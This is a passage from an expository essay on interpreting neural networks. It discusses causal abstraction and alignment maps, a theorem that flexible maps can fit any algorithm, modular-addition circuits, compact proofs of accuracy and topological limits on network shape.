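| No lost inputs | Two different inputs never produce the same activations in a layer. |
| Reachable answers | In every layer, some activations lead to each possible answer, without a tie. |
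| Enough room | Each variable in the algorithm can have its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer. |
| Same task | The network gives the right answer to every input. |

The requirement that looks hardest to satisfy is that layers give different inputs different activations. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights satisfies it with probability one, if its numbers have unlimited precision. They also ran a small trained network on 1,280,000 random inputs, repeated this ten times, and never found two with the same activations.

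The hand-built network does not satisfy this assumption, because its hidden units take the same values for 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 0, 0. So no map, however complicated, can match it to the rival circuit that starts by comparing *A*₁ with *A*₃ and *A*₂ with *A*₄. A match can therefore be impossible because the network discards information that the algorithm needs.

### How the proof builds a map

A different network for the same task could have a hidden layer of three units that produces different activations for each of the sixteen inputs. We want to show that this network implements the rival circuit.

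We first number the inputs by reading each as a binary number, so 0, 0, 0, 0 is 0 and 1, 1, 0, 0 is 12. The map translates the layer's activations on each input into that input's number written three times, which gives (0, 0, 0) and (12, 12, 12) for these two. Each coordinate alone identifies the input, so we can use it to look up the value of any variable in any algorithm. We let the first coordinate stand for the comparison of *A*₁ with *A*₃ and the second for the comparison of *A*₂ with *A*₄, and keep the third as a spare.

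Next, we run the network on 0, 0, 0, 0 but take the first coordinate from 1, 1, 0, 0, which gives (12, 0, 0). No input produces this combination, so we can choose which activations the map turns it back into. In the rival circuit, *A*₁ and *A*₃ differ on the second input while *A*₂ and *A*₄ match on the first, so the answer should be no. We therefore choose activations that make the later layers output no.

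We then do the same for every other mixed combination. Only 16 of the 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 combinations come from ordinary runs, so we are free to choose the activations for the other 4,080. Each combination needs its own activations, because otherwise we could not undo the map. We never run out of activations, since a small enough change to them leaves the network's answer the same.

For the original circuit, the same exchange should give yes, because *A*₁ and *A*₂ match in 1, 1, 0, 0. We only need a second map that turns (12, 0, 0) back into activations that lead to yes, with the other choices changed in the same way. Both circuits then fit the network perfectly, each with its own map, although they predict different results from exchanging their first comparison.

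The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer, using the spare coordinate to carry forward the information about the run that later layers need. It also covers infinitely many inputs, because there are more real numbers than items on any list, even an infinite one. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so that part of the result is an idealisation.

The construction hardly depends on how the network works. The network has to give different inputs different activations and be able to produce each answer, and the list of choices in the map supplies everything else needed for the match. In an ordinary run, the map translates the activations and then translates them back, which leaves them unchanged, so it cannot correct a wrong answer. The theorem therefore has to assume that the network already solves the task.

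### Experiments with linear and non-linear maps

The proof does not show whether training can find such a map. Sutter and colleagues tried to find one with distributed alignment search, using maps of increasing flexibility. The simplest maps selected neurons, the linear maps rotated or reflected the activations, and the non-linear maps were reversible neural networks.

In their most informative experiment, Sutter and colleagues knew which algorithm each network used because they had trained it to use that algorithm. Each input consisted of three pairs of objects, and the correct answer was yes if the first two pairs both matched or the last two pairs both matched. One algorithm, And-Or-And, evaluates the two conditions separately and then checks whether either holds. The other, And-Or, checks whether the middle pair matches and whether at least one of the outer pairs does. The table shows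 the interchange intervention accuracy in the layer where they had trained each network to store its variables.

| Algorithm the network learned | Map | Accuracy for And-Or-And | Accuracy for And-Or |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | linear | perfect | about 75% |
| And-Or-And | non-linear | close to perfect | close to perfect |
| And-Or | linear | about 65% | perfect |
| And-Or | non-linear | perfect | perfect |

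The linear maps identified the right algorithm in both networks. With the non-linear maps, a researcher who did not already know how the networks had learned the task could not have told which algorithm each one used.

A network trained on the same-different task showed a similar pattern. With linear maps, accuracy for an algorithm that makes both comparisons dropped substantially in the third layer, so a researcher might have concluded that the network stores the comparisons in earlier layers. With non-linear maps, accuracy was almost perfect in every layer. The most flexible map scored over 80 per cent even on an untrained network with random weights.

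Sutter and colleagues then tested Pythia, a family of language models. The task was again to give the name that appears only once in a sentence, and the proposed algorithm has a single variable for the order of the names. Of the four sizes they tested, from 31 million to 410 million weights, only the two largest learned the task. The non-linear maps could still align the algorithm with models of every size, and they reached 100 per cent at every size when the weights were random.

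The theorem does not cover these untrained models, because they do not solve the task. They could still score 100 per cent because the test included only runs with an exchange, in which the map can steer the network towards the right answer. If the test had also included ordinary runs, the models' mistakes on them would have lowered the score.

The 410-million-weight model began to master the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map was almost perfect at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on, and linear maps came close only for the finished model. A simpler map was therefore enough once the model had learned more of the task.

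### Where the search failed

No map matched the same-different network to one hypothesis, which holds that the network stores the first object unchanged and then calculates the answer in a single step. Accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, and did not exceed 55 per cent even on the 1,280,000 exchanges used to train the map. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on only 1,000 exchanges, it scored over 99 per cent on those, so it could memorise that many but not 1,280,000.

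The reason seems to be that the network barely keeps its inputs distinct. Among inputs that agreed on both comparisons, the closest two were about 0.085 apart, but their activations in the third layer were only about 0.0003 apart. For inputs that differed on a comparison, the smallest distance in that layer was still about 0.015. The network had nearly erased the information about which objects it had received, while preserving whether they matched. No information was lost by the theorem's strict standard, but training the map could not recover what was left.

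Geiger, Harding and Icard write that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn the maps whose existence the theorem guarantees. These networks did fail on the hypothesis about the first object, but they easily learned most of the other maps. The search for a map also failed in one of five further training runs of the largest Pythia model, although the model had learned the task. Sutter and colleagues suspect that they had not tuned the search well enough.

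### Rocks, programs and causes

Philosophers have long worried that physical systems might be matched to programs just as easily. Suppose that running a program only requires a system to pass through states that we can label with the program's states in the right order. Then a rock that warms from 14.1 to 14.2 to 14.3 degrees has run a program that goes through states *P*, *Q* and *P*, because we can label the first and last temperatures *P* and the middle one *Q*. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 made arguments of this type famous, and Geiger, Harding and Icard trace an earlier version to Ian Hinckfuss.

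David Chalmers replied in 1996 that implementing a computation requires matching its causal structure. In his account, a computation's state has several components, like the cells of a memory. A physical system implements the computation only if it divides into parts whose causal relations mirror the relations between those components. The labels on the rock fail this test because they cover only what happened, not what the rock would have done if it had started in *Q*.

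The theorem shows that a reply of this kind is not enough for neural networks. Its maps give each variable a separate coordinate and produce the right result for every exchange, including combinations that never occur in ordinary runs, so demanding correct counterfactuals excludes no algorithm for the networks it covers. Geiger, Harding and Icard think the theorem plausibly applies to all the earlier causal accounts of implementation as well. It is narrower than Putnam's and Searle's arguments in one respect, since it does not cover objects such as rocks, which do not solve the same-different task.

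Chalmers could require the parts to be physical, such as individual memory cells, rather than coordinates that a map defines. This requirement would be causal, and it would block the proof. But it would also exclude the rotated coordinates that researchers needed to find the three-gate circuit in a trained network. Whether a network implements an algorithm would also depend on the computer running it, since another computer might store the same activations differently.

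### Several explanations with whole neurons

Restricting maps to whole neurons does not guarantee a single explanation either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possibility.

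Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that give the right answers on their own, and found 85 with perfect accuracy. A single circuit could also have more than one valid interpretation in terms of logic gates. They then started from just two algorithms and tested which groups of neurons could hold each algorithm's variables. One algorithm checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether the inputs are not both 1. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. Both algorithms fitted the network, and the search found 159 mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent.

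The two algorithms are different explanations, not one explanation worded two ways. If both inputs are 0, the first algorithm's "at least one" condition is false, and if both are 1, its "not both" condition is false. The second algorithm has the same intermediate values in both cases. The network's intermediate steps therefore distinguish two zeros from two ones under the first algorithm but not under the second. Méloux and colleagues call such explanations incompatible because they have the same purpose and simplify in the same way but propose different computations.

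An interventionist could accept both algorithms, because each mapping correctly describes how to change the network's output and causal claims are always relative to a choice of variables. Méloux and colleagues discuss both settling for explanations that predict behaviour or help to control it and adding stricter criteria. Someone who wants to know which steps the network takes needs stricter criteria, which the interchange test cannot provide because all these mappings pass it.

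### Cheap implementation, demanding explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that, if any translation is allowed, a network that meets the theorem's conditions implements every algorithm for its task. They find this tolerable because they consider implementation a minimal notion. Each map guarantees control over the network and correct answers to every what-if question posed in the algorithm's terms, and it lets an experimenter change one variable without disturbing the rest. They compare the theorem with positive results such as Conant and Ashby's 1970 claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it.

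They think the problem lies in explanation. They find it hard to see what more we could ask for if we only wanted to explain a fixed set of inputs and outputs for one network at one moment. But usually we have seen only a sample of a system's behaviour, and we want to know how it will handle new cases or respond to further training. Suppose a child can compare a pair of shapes with a pair of faces. If she uses the three-gate algorithm, she should also be able to handle a pair of arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. A map built from a list of past inputs has no entry for arrows, so it gives us no reason to expect her to succeed.

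This reply is right about prediction but gives too much weight to successful control. An experimenter with a non-linear map could make an untrained Pythia model produce the right names, which the model could not do on its own. The map had learned from a million exchanges how to change the activations. Her success is evidence about the map and the model together, but it is little evidence about what the model does when nobody intervenes. Even for one network at one moment, we can reasonably ask how much of the algorithm the network already contained.

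Geiger, Harding and Icard also consider ruling out contrived maps by requiring "natural" variables or by relying on an independent theory of what a system's parts represent. They acknowledge that such requirements would have to rest on something other than a pure interventionist account of causal explanation. This is a significant concession from defenders of a causal view, because it means the interventionist theory supplies the test without determining which maps to allow.

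### Restricting the map to linear functions

Most researchers avoid the problem by using only linear maps. One reason to do so is that each layer of a network begins by computing weighted sums of the activations before it, so it can read a feature that lies along one direction with a single weighted sum. Decoding a complicated arrangement would take further steps. The networks that had learned And-Or-And and And-Or also support the restriction, since only linear maps could distinguish the two algorithms.

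But some networks store information in non-linear ways. Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, to repeat lists of symbols. The direction of an activation pattern encoded the symbol, and its size encoded the symbol's position in the list. A linear map cannot separate several symbols stored along the same line. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no such case in a large pretrained language model, although some features in these models need more than one dimension.

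Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps assume in advance how a network stores information, which interpretability was supposed to investigate, but if they allow any map, they can match any network to any algorithm. Sutter and colleagues feel drawn to the linear view because linear accuracy rose with the Pythia model's own performance, but they admit that they cannot turn this intuition into an argument. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself, so even linear maps may supply part of the solution.

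The case for linear maps rests on the formula for a layer, which is the same whether we think of the network as a machine or as a piece of arithmetic, so it does not rely on a causal principle. A non-causal account needs some restriction on the maps at least as much. Suppose we only compare the network's steps with an algorithm's steps on ordinary inputs, without interventions. If every layer gives different inputs different activations, a complicated enough map can read the value of any variable from any layer, and every step will match. This is easier than matching under interventions, because we do not have to choose activations for mixed combinations. Researchers who used probes had the same problem around 2020, when they argued about how powerful a probe could be before it started to solve the task itself. According to Sutter and colleagues, they never settled the matter.

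### Asking for success on new inputs

The results of the Pythia experiments depended on how new the test inputs were. In the main test, the sentences were new but the names had appeared in training. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, they could no longer find a working map for the untrained 410-million-weight model. For the fully trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear map did reasonably well. Changing the names therefore distinguished the model that had learned the task from the untrained one.

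This requirement does not refute the theorem, which covers all inputs, including untried ones, so some map will pass every future test. But researchers have to learn their map from a sample, and a map that depends on a long list of exceptions is unlikely to be right about cases outside that sample. Huang and colleagues improved their predictions using only linear maps, which gives a practical reason to value variables that still work when the wording or currency changes.

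Success on new inputs is still not enough to identify an algorithm. The non-linear maps for And-Or-And and And-Or worked on exchanges that were not used in training, even though one of the algorithms was wrong. Both explanations of the "exclusive or" network also fit every possible case. To tell two algorithms apart, a researcher has to find inputs for which they lead to different predictions, and for some pairs there may be none.

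Interventionists and number theorists both value this kind of stability. The formula *n*² + *n* + 41 gives a prime number for every *n* from 0 to 39 but fails at 40, where it gives 41 × 41. Nobody needs a view about causes to see that forty successes were a poor reason to trust the formula, or that a proof covering every *n* would have been a better one.

### Counting the complexity of the map

One could also measure an explanation's complexity by adding the length of its map to the length of its algorithm. The map for the rival circuit needed 4,080 separate choices, while the map in the earlier example with two neurons needed only a single angle of rotation. By this measure, the rival circuit no longer looks simple, because most of its complexity is in the map.

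Researchers have proposed several ways to weigh a probe's simplicity against its accuracy, such as measuring how well it can memorise arbitrary labels, or how short a description of the data it allows. None of them settles how much accuracy to give up for a simpler map. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide whether a linear map that is right 90 per cent of the time is better than a non-linear map that is always right. The length of a description also depends on the language used to write it. For example, a rotation takes longer to describe neuron by neuron than in terms of directions.

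Geiger, Harding and Icard give a reason to expect trained networks to implement simple algorithms. Both people and neural networks seem to learn in ways that favour compact descriptions, and there is some evidence that networks replace memorised answers with general methods at about the time they begin to handle new cases. This empirical claim about learning could be false for a particular network. The preference for short descriptions is also not specific to causal explanation, since a mathematician also prefers a formula for a sequence to a list of its terms.

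Researchers can report a map's complexity next to its accuracy even without an agreed way to weigh one against the other. Readers could then distinguish an eight-layer map that scores almost 100 per cent on an untrained language model from a linear map that scores nearly as high on a trained one.

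## Explaining a network by formula and proof

A mathematician could try to explain the hand-built network by simplifying its equations until anyone could see why its answers are right. She would not need an alignment map or have to change anything inside the network. If the result explains the network as well as the three-gate circuit does, causal abstraction has a rival that uses no causal terms.

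### The hand-built network in one line

For any number *d*, ReLU(*d*) + ReLU(−*d*) equals the absolute value |*d*|, because one of the terms is |*d*| and the other is 0. In the network that Geiger and colleagues built, *H*₁ + *H*₂ is therefore |*X*₁ − *X*₂|, which we can call *a*, and *H*₃ + *H*₄ is |*X*₃ − *X*₄|, which we can call *b*. By the same rule, *K*₁ + *K*₂ is |*a* − *b*|. Neither *a* nor *b* can be negative, so *K*₃ is *a* and *K*₄ is *b*. Putting these into the formula for the output gives

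$$Y=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(|a-b|-0.99\,(a+b)\big).$$

On binary inputs, *a* and *b* can only be 0 or 1, so two cases cover all sixteen inputs. If *a* and *b* are equal, |*a* − *b*| is 0 and the rest of the formula is 0 or −1.98, so the output is 0, which means yes. If they differ, the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which means no. A pair matches when its difference is 0, so the output means yes exactly when both pairs match or neither does.

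The formula also covers inputs other than 0 and 1. If *M* is the larger of *a* and *b*, and *m* the smaller, then |*a* − *b*| is *M* − *m* and *a* + *b* is *M* + *m*, so

$$Y=\mathrm{ReLU}(0.01\,M-1.99\,m).$$

The output is positive only if *M* is more than 199 times *m*. On the input 0, 1, 0, 0.001, both pairs differ and the right answer is yes, but *Y* is about 0.008 and the network answers no. No exchange among the sixteen binary inputs could have revealed this error. The weight of 0.99 sets the threshold of 199. With a weight of exactly 1, the expression inside the ReLU would be −2*m*, which is never positive, so the network would answer yes to everything. With a weight of 0.9, it would start making mistakes once one difference was more than 19 times the other.

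Algebra alone was enough to answer what-if questions about other inputs and weights, but questions about hidden units are harder. On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, the units *K*₂ and *K*₄ are both 1. Setting *K*₂ to 0 changes the answer to yes, while setting *K*₄ to 0 leaves it at no. Someone who knew only the one-line formula could not work out either result, because *K*₂ and *K*₄ do not appear in it. Another network might store just *M* and *m* in its last hidden layer and return ReLU(0.01*M* − 1.99*m*). It would give the same output on every input but have no unit corresponding to *K*₄.

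The derivation does not supply the missing information either, since some of its lines contain quantities, such as *a* + *b*, that are not the value of any unit. To answer questions about hidden units, the mathematician needs a separate formula for each unit, and a list of formulas that she can replace one at a time is a structural causal model. So the layer-by-layer formula makes the same formal assumptions as causal abstraction, without the causal vocabulary. The input-output formula avoids those assumptions, but she can answer fewer questions with it.

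### Addition on a circle

Nobody chooses the weights of a trained network to fit a formula, so researchers have to find one that fits approximately. They have done this most thoroughly for modular addition, in which numbers start again from 0 after a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. They showed it 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually answered nearly all the others correctly.

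According to Nanda and colleagues, the network places each number on a circle and adds the angles. With five numbers instead of 113, the positions are 72 degrees apart. To add 3 and 4, the network would start from the angles 216° and 288°, whose cosines are about −0.81 and 0.31 and whose sines are about −0.59 and −0.95. Two identities from school trigonometry then give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

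$$\begin{aligned}
\cos(\alpha+\beta)&=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta\approx-0.81,\\
\sin(\alpha+\beta)&=\sin\alpha\cos\beta+\cos\alpha\sin\beta\approx0.59.
\end{aligned}$$

The angle with this cosine and sine is 144°, the position of the number 2. This is the correct answer, because 3 + 4 = 7, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. The network scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between its position and 144°. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.31, and 0 and 4 score −0.81.

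With 113 numbers on one circle, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, too close for comfort. The trained network therefore uses five circles, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 places apart. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the numbers next to it about −2. For inputs *x* and *y* and a possible answer *c*, the score is approximately

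$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_k \alpha_k\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(x+y-c)\Big),$$

where *k* runs over the five frequencies and α*ₖ* is the weight of each.

### Evidence from weights and evidence from ablations

Nanda and colleagues found much of their evidence without changing the network. The weights that encode the input numbers repeat at only six frequencies, and later layers use five of them. The weights that turn hidden activations into scores are made up of sines and cosines at those five frequencies, apart from a remainder under 0.55 per cent of their total size. The researchers also recorded the hidden activations on every pair of inputs. Along each of the ten directions that the output weights use, the sine or cosine of the combined angle explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variance in the activations. The formula for the network's scores explained 95 per cent of their variance.

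For 433 of the 512 hidden units, they then replaced the activation with a short expression in sines and cosines of a single frequency. This raised the loss by 3 per cent and did not change accuracy. Removing the ten directions from the hidden layer raised the loss to 5.27, above the 4.73 from giving every answer equal probability. Keeping only those directions halved the original loss.

Some of these ablations add less evidence than they seem to. The output weights use almost nothing except the ten directions, so anyone who had inspected those weights could have predicted that removing the directions would be disastrous. In another test, Nanda and colleagues removed whole frequencies from the final scores. Removing any of the five did serious damage, while removing all the others cut the loss by 70 per cent. But this is a calculation on a table of outputs and requires no change to any hidden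 unit. Replacing the 433 units is a real intervention. It shows that the part of their activity the formula misses makes little difference to the answer, which the percentages of variance alone do not establish.

The formula also helped explain the course of the network's training. The network mastered its training pairs early but did poorly on new ones until about round 10,000 of training, when it improved abruptly. The researchers measured how well earlier versions performed with only the five frequencies, and found that the circular method had been developing gradually since about round 1,400. The abrupt improvement came while training was removing what the network had memorised. An alignment map for the finished network would not have explained how the network learned.

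### A second formula with the same answers

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that a similar network seemed to use another method. They called the addition of angles the Clock algorithm and the new one the Pizza algorithm. Instead of adding the angles, the Pizza algorithm finds the midpoint between the two input positions. The midpoint's direction depends on the sum of the numbers, and its distance from the centre of the circle depends on their difference. The score for a possible answer is the Clock score multiplied by an extra factor:

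$$\left|\cos\!\Big(\frac{\pi k}{p}(x-y)\Big)\right|\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi k}{p}(x+y-c)\Big),$$

where *p* is the number of positions on the circle. With five positions, three kinds of pair leave a remainder of 2.

| Numbers to add | Clock score for the answer 2 | Pizza score for the answer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 0 and 2 | 1 | 0.31 |

Both methods choose 2 every time, so we have to compare their scores to distinguish them. Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers trained on remainders after division by 59. One had constant attention, meaning it could not vary how strongly it drew on each input. When they isolated one circle in this network, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula about 75 per cent.

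The Pizza method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a twelve-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. Combining several circles helps, because numbers that are opposite on one may be close together on another. The network's accuracy was 32.8 per cent with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three.

Zhong and colleagues also calculated how a slight change to the encoding of either number would affect a score. The two effects should be equal in the Pizza algorithm but generally not in the Clock algorithm, which multiplies the inputs. Their similarity was 99 per cent in the network with constant attention and 33 per cent in the ordinary transformer. The researchers thus used calculus to answer what-if questions about the networks' internal values.

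### Later revisions

Neither study explained how the hidden units carry out the non-linear step. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, did so for the Pizza algorithm. They noticed that each unit's output weights follow a wave shifted by twice the angle of its input wave. Adding up many such units approximates an integral, the area under a curve, with each unit contributing one rectangle. Writing *s* for the angle of the midpoint and *t* for the angle of the possible answer, the integral is

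$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(s+\varphi)\big)\cos(t+2\varphi)\,d\varphi=\tfrac23\cos(2s-t).$$

The midpoint lies at half the combined angle, so the network needs the angle 2*s*. The doubling comes from the sum rather than from any individual unit, and this is easier to see from the integral than from experiments on single units.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and Pizza algorithms are versions of a single strategy. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from several remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each frequency narrows down the possible answers, and only the right answer fits every frequency well.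 McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, their bound implies that four random frequencies have at least an even chance of scoring the right answer above every other by a tenth of the maximum score, and the network of Nanda and colleagues used five.

In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined two networks released by Zhong and colleagues, one supposed to use the Clock algorithm and the other the Pizza algorithm. In both, two dimensions accounted for over 99 per cent of the variance in a group of hidden units before the ReLU, and the inputs formed the disc of midpoints that the Pizza algorithm predicts. They found the same tendency across hundreds of newly trained networks, and concluded that the Clock algorithm is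 possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

In all these revisions, the formula for the scores has stayed close to a sum of cosines that peaks at the right answer. The revisions differ in the steps by which the network is said to compute those scores. A good fit between a formula and the outputs is therefore weaker evidence about the network's method than it first seemed.

Researchers in 2026 studied why training produces these patterns. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) uses the equations that govern training to derive the angle doubling that Yip and colleagues had observed. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in a model that generates images. But *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) proves that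 a single neuron trained on the task need not settle on a single frequency. The counterexample shows that the task and the training method alone do not guarantee the pattern, though it does not contradict the findings about wider networks.

### How understanding shortens a proof

A formula that explains 95 per cent of the variance is an approximation, so it does not prove anything about the network's answers. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found a way to turn an approximate explanation into a guarantee about a network's performance in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average.

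The networks give more attention to larger numbers and copy the number that gets the most. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so a 20 gets roughly 40 times as much as a 17. To prove that a network reaches a certain accuracy, Gross and colleagues first define a calculation on its weights and show that, for any network of this design, the result cannot exceed the true accuracy. They then carry out the calculation for the network in question. They measure the length of the proof by the number of arithmetic operations this takes.

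The most obvious way to calculate the network's accuracy is to run it on all 16.8 million possible lists. This gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the network, like checking the hand-built network on sixteen inputs one by one. A much shorter proof uses the fact that the network's output mixes what it copies from each number. If the network is right on certain simple lists, it must also be right on mixtures of them. For example, to cover the list 9, 20, 5, 12, it is enough to check lists that contain 20 (the largest number), 12 (the last number) and at most one of 9 and 5.

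Even shorter proofs rely on the finding that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. They replace the full table of attention values with simpler patterns and assume that the remainder does as much harm as possible. Gross and colleagues call this a pessimal ablation. It is a worst case in an inequality, whereas an ordinary ablation is something a researcher does to a running network.

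The table gives results for five of the 102 proof strategies, averaged over the 151 networks. The last column gives the estimated number of free parameters that the explanation does not account for.

| Proof strategy | Operations | Accuracy proved | Unexplained parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every list | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Check simple lists only | 2²⁵ | 95.31% | 2¹⁴ |
| Also simplify by size | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
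| The same, without an averaging step | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Reduce attention to its main patterns | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |

The averaging step shows how a little understanding of a network can tighten a bound. Suppose one part of the network adds 10 to a score whenever the largest number is odd, and another part subtracts 10 in the same cases, so the two cancel. A proof that takes the worst case for each part separately would still allow for a loss of 10. Moving the average effect of one part into the other before taking the worst case removes this impossible loss from the bound.

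Gross and colleagues also found that explanations closer to the network's actual workings tended to give better bounds for proofs of the same length. The relationship was far from exact, accounting for about 41 per cent of the variation in the group of proofs where it was clearest. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applies the method to networks that learn a family of operations that includes modular addition. Its proofs succeeded for a large fraction of the networks, and many of the networks where they failed did not fit the proposed explanation. A failed proof can therefore indicate that the explanation is wrong, though it may also mean that researchers have not found a good enough proof.

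### When small errors add up

The main obstacle to proofs about larger networks is that errors with no known structure accumulate. Suppose a calculation contains 100 errors, each of size 0.01. In the worst case they add up to 1. If their signs are independent and random, the total is usually about 0.1. A proof has to allow for the worst case unless someone can show why it does not occur.

Gross and colleagues ran into this problem within a single layer. Their simplified version of the attention table was very accurate. But the table is a product of several matrices, and when they simplified each matrix separately and allowed for the worst combination of errors, the possible error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, which made the bound useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. Their networks also lacked the ordinary hidden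 layers that most transformers have. Yip and colleagues later derived an error bound for a layer of that kind without running it on every pair of inputs, but again in a small network that does modular addition.

To get around this problem, Gross and colleagues suggest giving up certainty and considering typical cases instead of worst cases. They cite *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, which funded Gross and colleagues' study. A heuristic explanation of this kind supports an estimate instead of a proof. Someone using it treats quantities as unrelated until given a reason to think otherwise, then revises the estimate. For the 100 errors, the estimated total would be about 0.1 until someone pointed out that most have the same sign.

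This presumption isn't a causal principle, though it resembles the statistical principles that scientists use to infer causes from data, which exact causal abstraction doesn't use. A mathematician makes the same presumption when she estimates how often two sevens in a row occur among the digits of π, where no digit causes the next. Her estimate could be wrong if the digits had a pattern she didn't know about, and an estimate of a network's accuracy could be wrong for the same reason.

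### Guarantees, cost and control

A wrong explanation can pass an interchange test perfectly if the map is flexible enough. In a compact proof, a wrong explanation makes the bound weaker or the calculation longer, but it cannot make the bound false. A contrived map would also make the proof longer, because the proof would have to check every separate choice in the map.

*Evaluating Explanations (2025)* recommends compact proofs as a test for causal-mechanistic explanations that researchers have found by other means, and says that a useful bound generally requires such an explanation. The proofs need details of how the network works inside, but they use them as facts about matrices and inequalities, and would remain valid if nobody regarded the steps as causes.

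A proof of 95.31 per cent accuracy leaves nearly 800,000 lists on which the network could be wrong, and does not identify the errors. Someone who only wanted to know the average accuracy could test 10,000 random lists and expect to be within about 0.06 percentage points of it. The compact proof is more useful for measuring how well researchers understand the network, or when even a small chance of a misleading sample is unacceptable.

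Causal abstraction is far easier to apply to large models than formulas and proofs are. Huang and colleagues used it on a language model with 8 billion weights. The formulas and proofs come from small networks with precisely defined tasks, and Nanda and colleagues say their analysis took a great deal of manual work. But a single formula can cover many networks. McCracken and colleagues describe networks of different designs, depths and moduli with one strategy, while an alignment map usually has to be found again for each trained network.

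An interchange experiment is the most direct guide for someone who wants to change a network's behaviour, because it identifies activations to overwrite and shows the result. An accuracy bound does not identify what to change, but it can help an engineer who has already decided. The general part of the proof by Gross and colleagues holds for every network of the same design, so the engineer can edit the weights, repeat the calculation and obtain a bound for the edited network before running it on any input.

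## Limits set by a network's shape and size

A compact proof starts from the weights of one network. Other proofs cover every network of a given shape, whatever its weights, and can show that no amount of training would enable such a network to do a certain task. Because these proofs don't follow the steps of any particular calculation, they are good candidates for non-causal explanations.

### Kostić's four conditions

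In mathematics, topology studies the features of a shape that survive stretching and bending but not tearing, such as the number of holes. Network scientists also use the word for the pattern of connections in a graph. Rabiza (2026) uses both senses in *Topological explanations of deep neural networks*. He treats neural networks as mechanisms in other work, but here he argues that some facts about their behaviour depend on topology and have a non-causal explanation.

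He takes his standard from the philosopher Daniel Kostić's *Topological Explanations*, which gives four conditions under which one thing's topological property explains another thing's empirical property. The first thing must have the topological property, and the second must have the empirical one. If the topological property had been different, the empirical one would have been different too. Finally, citing the topological property must answer the question someone is asking. For example, an infection may spread quickly because people's contacts form a "small-world" network, in which short chains link almost everyone. If the contacts had formed a regular grid, the infection would have spread more slowly.

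The third condition is the most important. Kostić stresses that it involves changing the contacts while keeping the mathematics fixed. He contrasts this with Philippe Huneman's account, which relies on what would happen if a theorem about small-world networks were false. Kostić's version therefore avoids the earlier problem of determining what else would change if ReLU(0) were 1.

### Why one hidden unit cannot separate the middle from the ends

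Rabiza's main example comes from a blog post by Olah (2014), *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology*. A network receives one number *x* and has to say which of two classes it belongs to. Class *A* lies in the middle of a line and class *B* at both ends:

$$A=\left[-\tfrac13,\tfrac13\right],\qquad B=\left[-1,-\tfrac23\right]\cup\left[\tfrac23,1\right].$$

Suppose that every hidden layer has just one unit. Units usually apply a function that never decreases, such as ReLU or the sigmoid σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ), to their weighted input. As a unit's input grows, its activation therefore either never falls or never rises, depending on the sign of the weight. Such a function is called monotone. Feeding one monotone function into another gives a monotone function, so the network's final score *f*(*x*) is monotone however many layers there are.

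The network chooses a class by comparing this score with a threshold. Consider the inputs −0.8, 0 and 0.8, which belong to *B*, *A* and *B*. Because *f* is monotone, either

$$f(-0.8)\le f(0)\le f(0.8)\qquad\text{or}\qquad f(-0.8)\ge f(0)\ge f(0.8).$$

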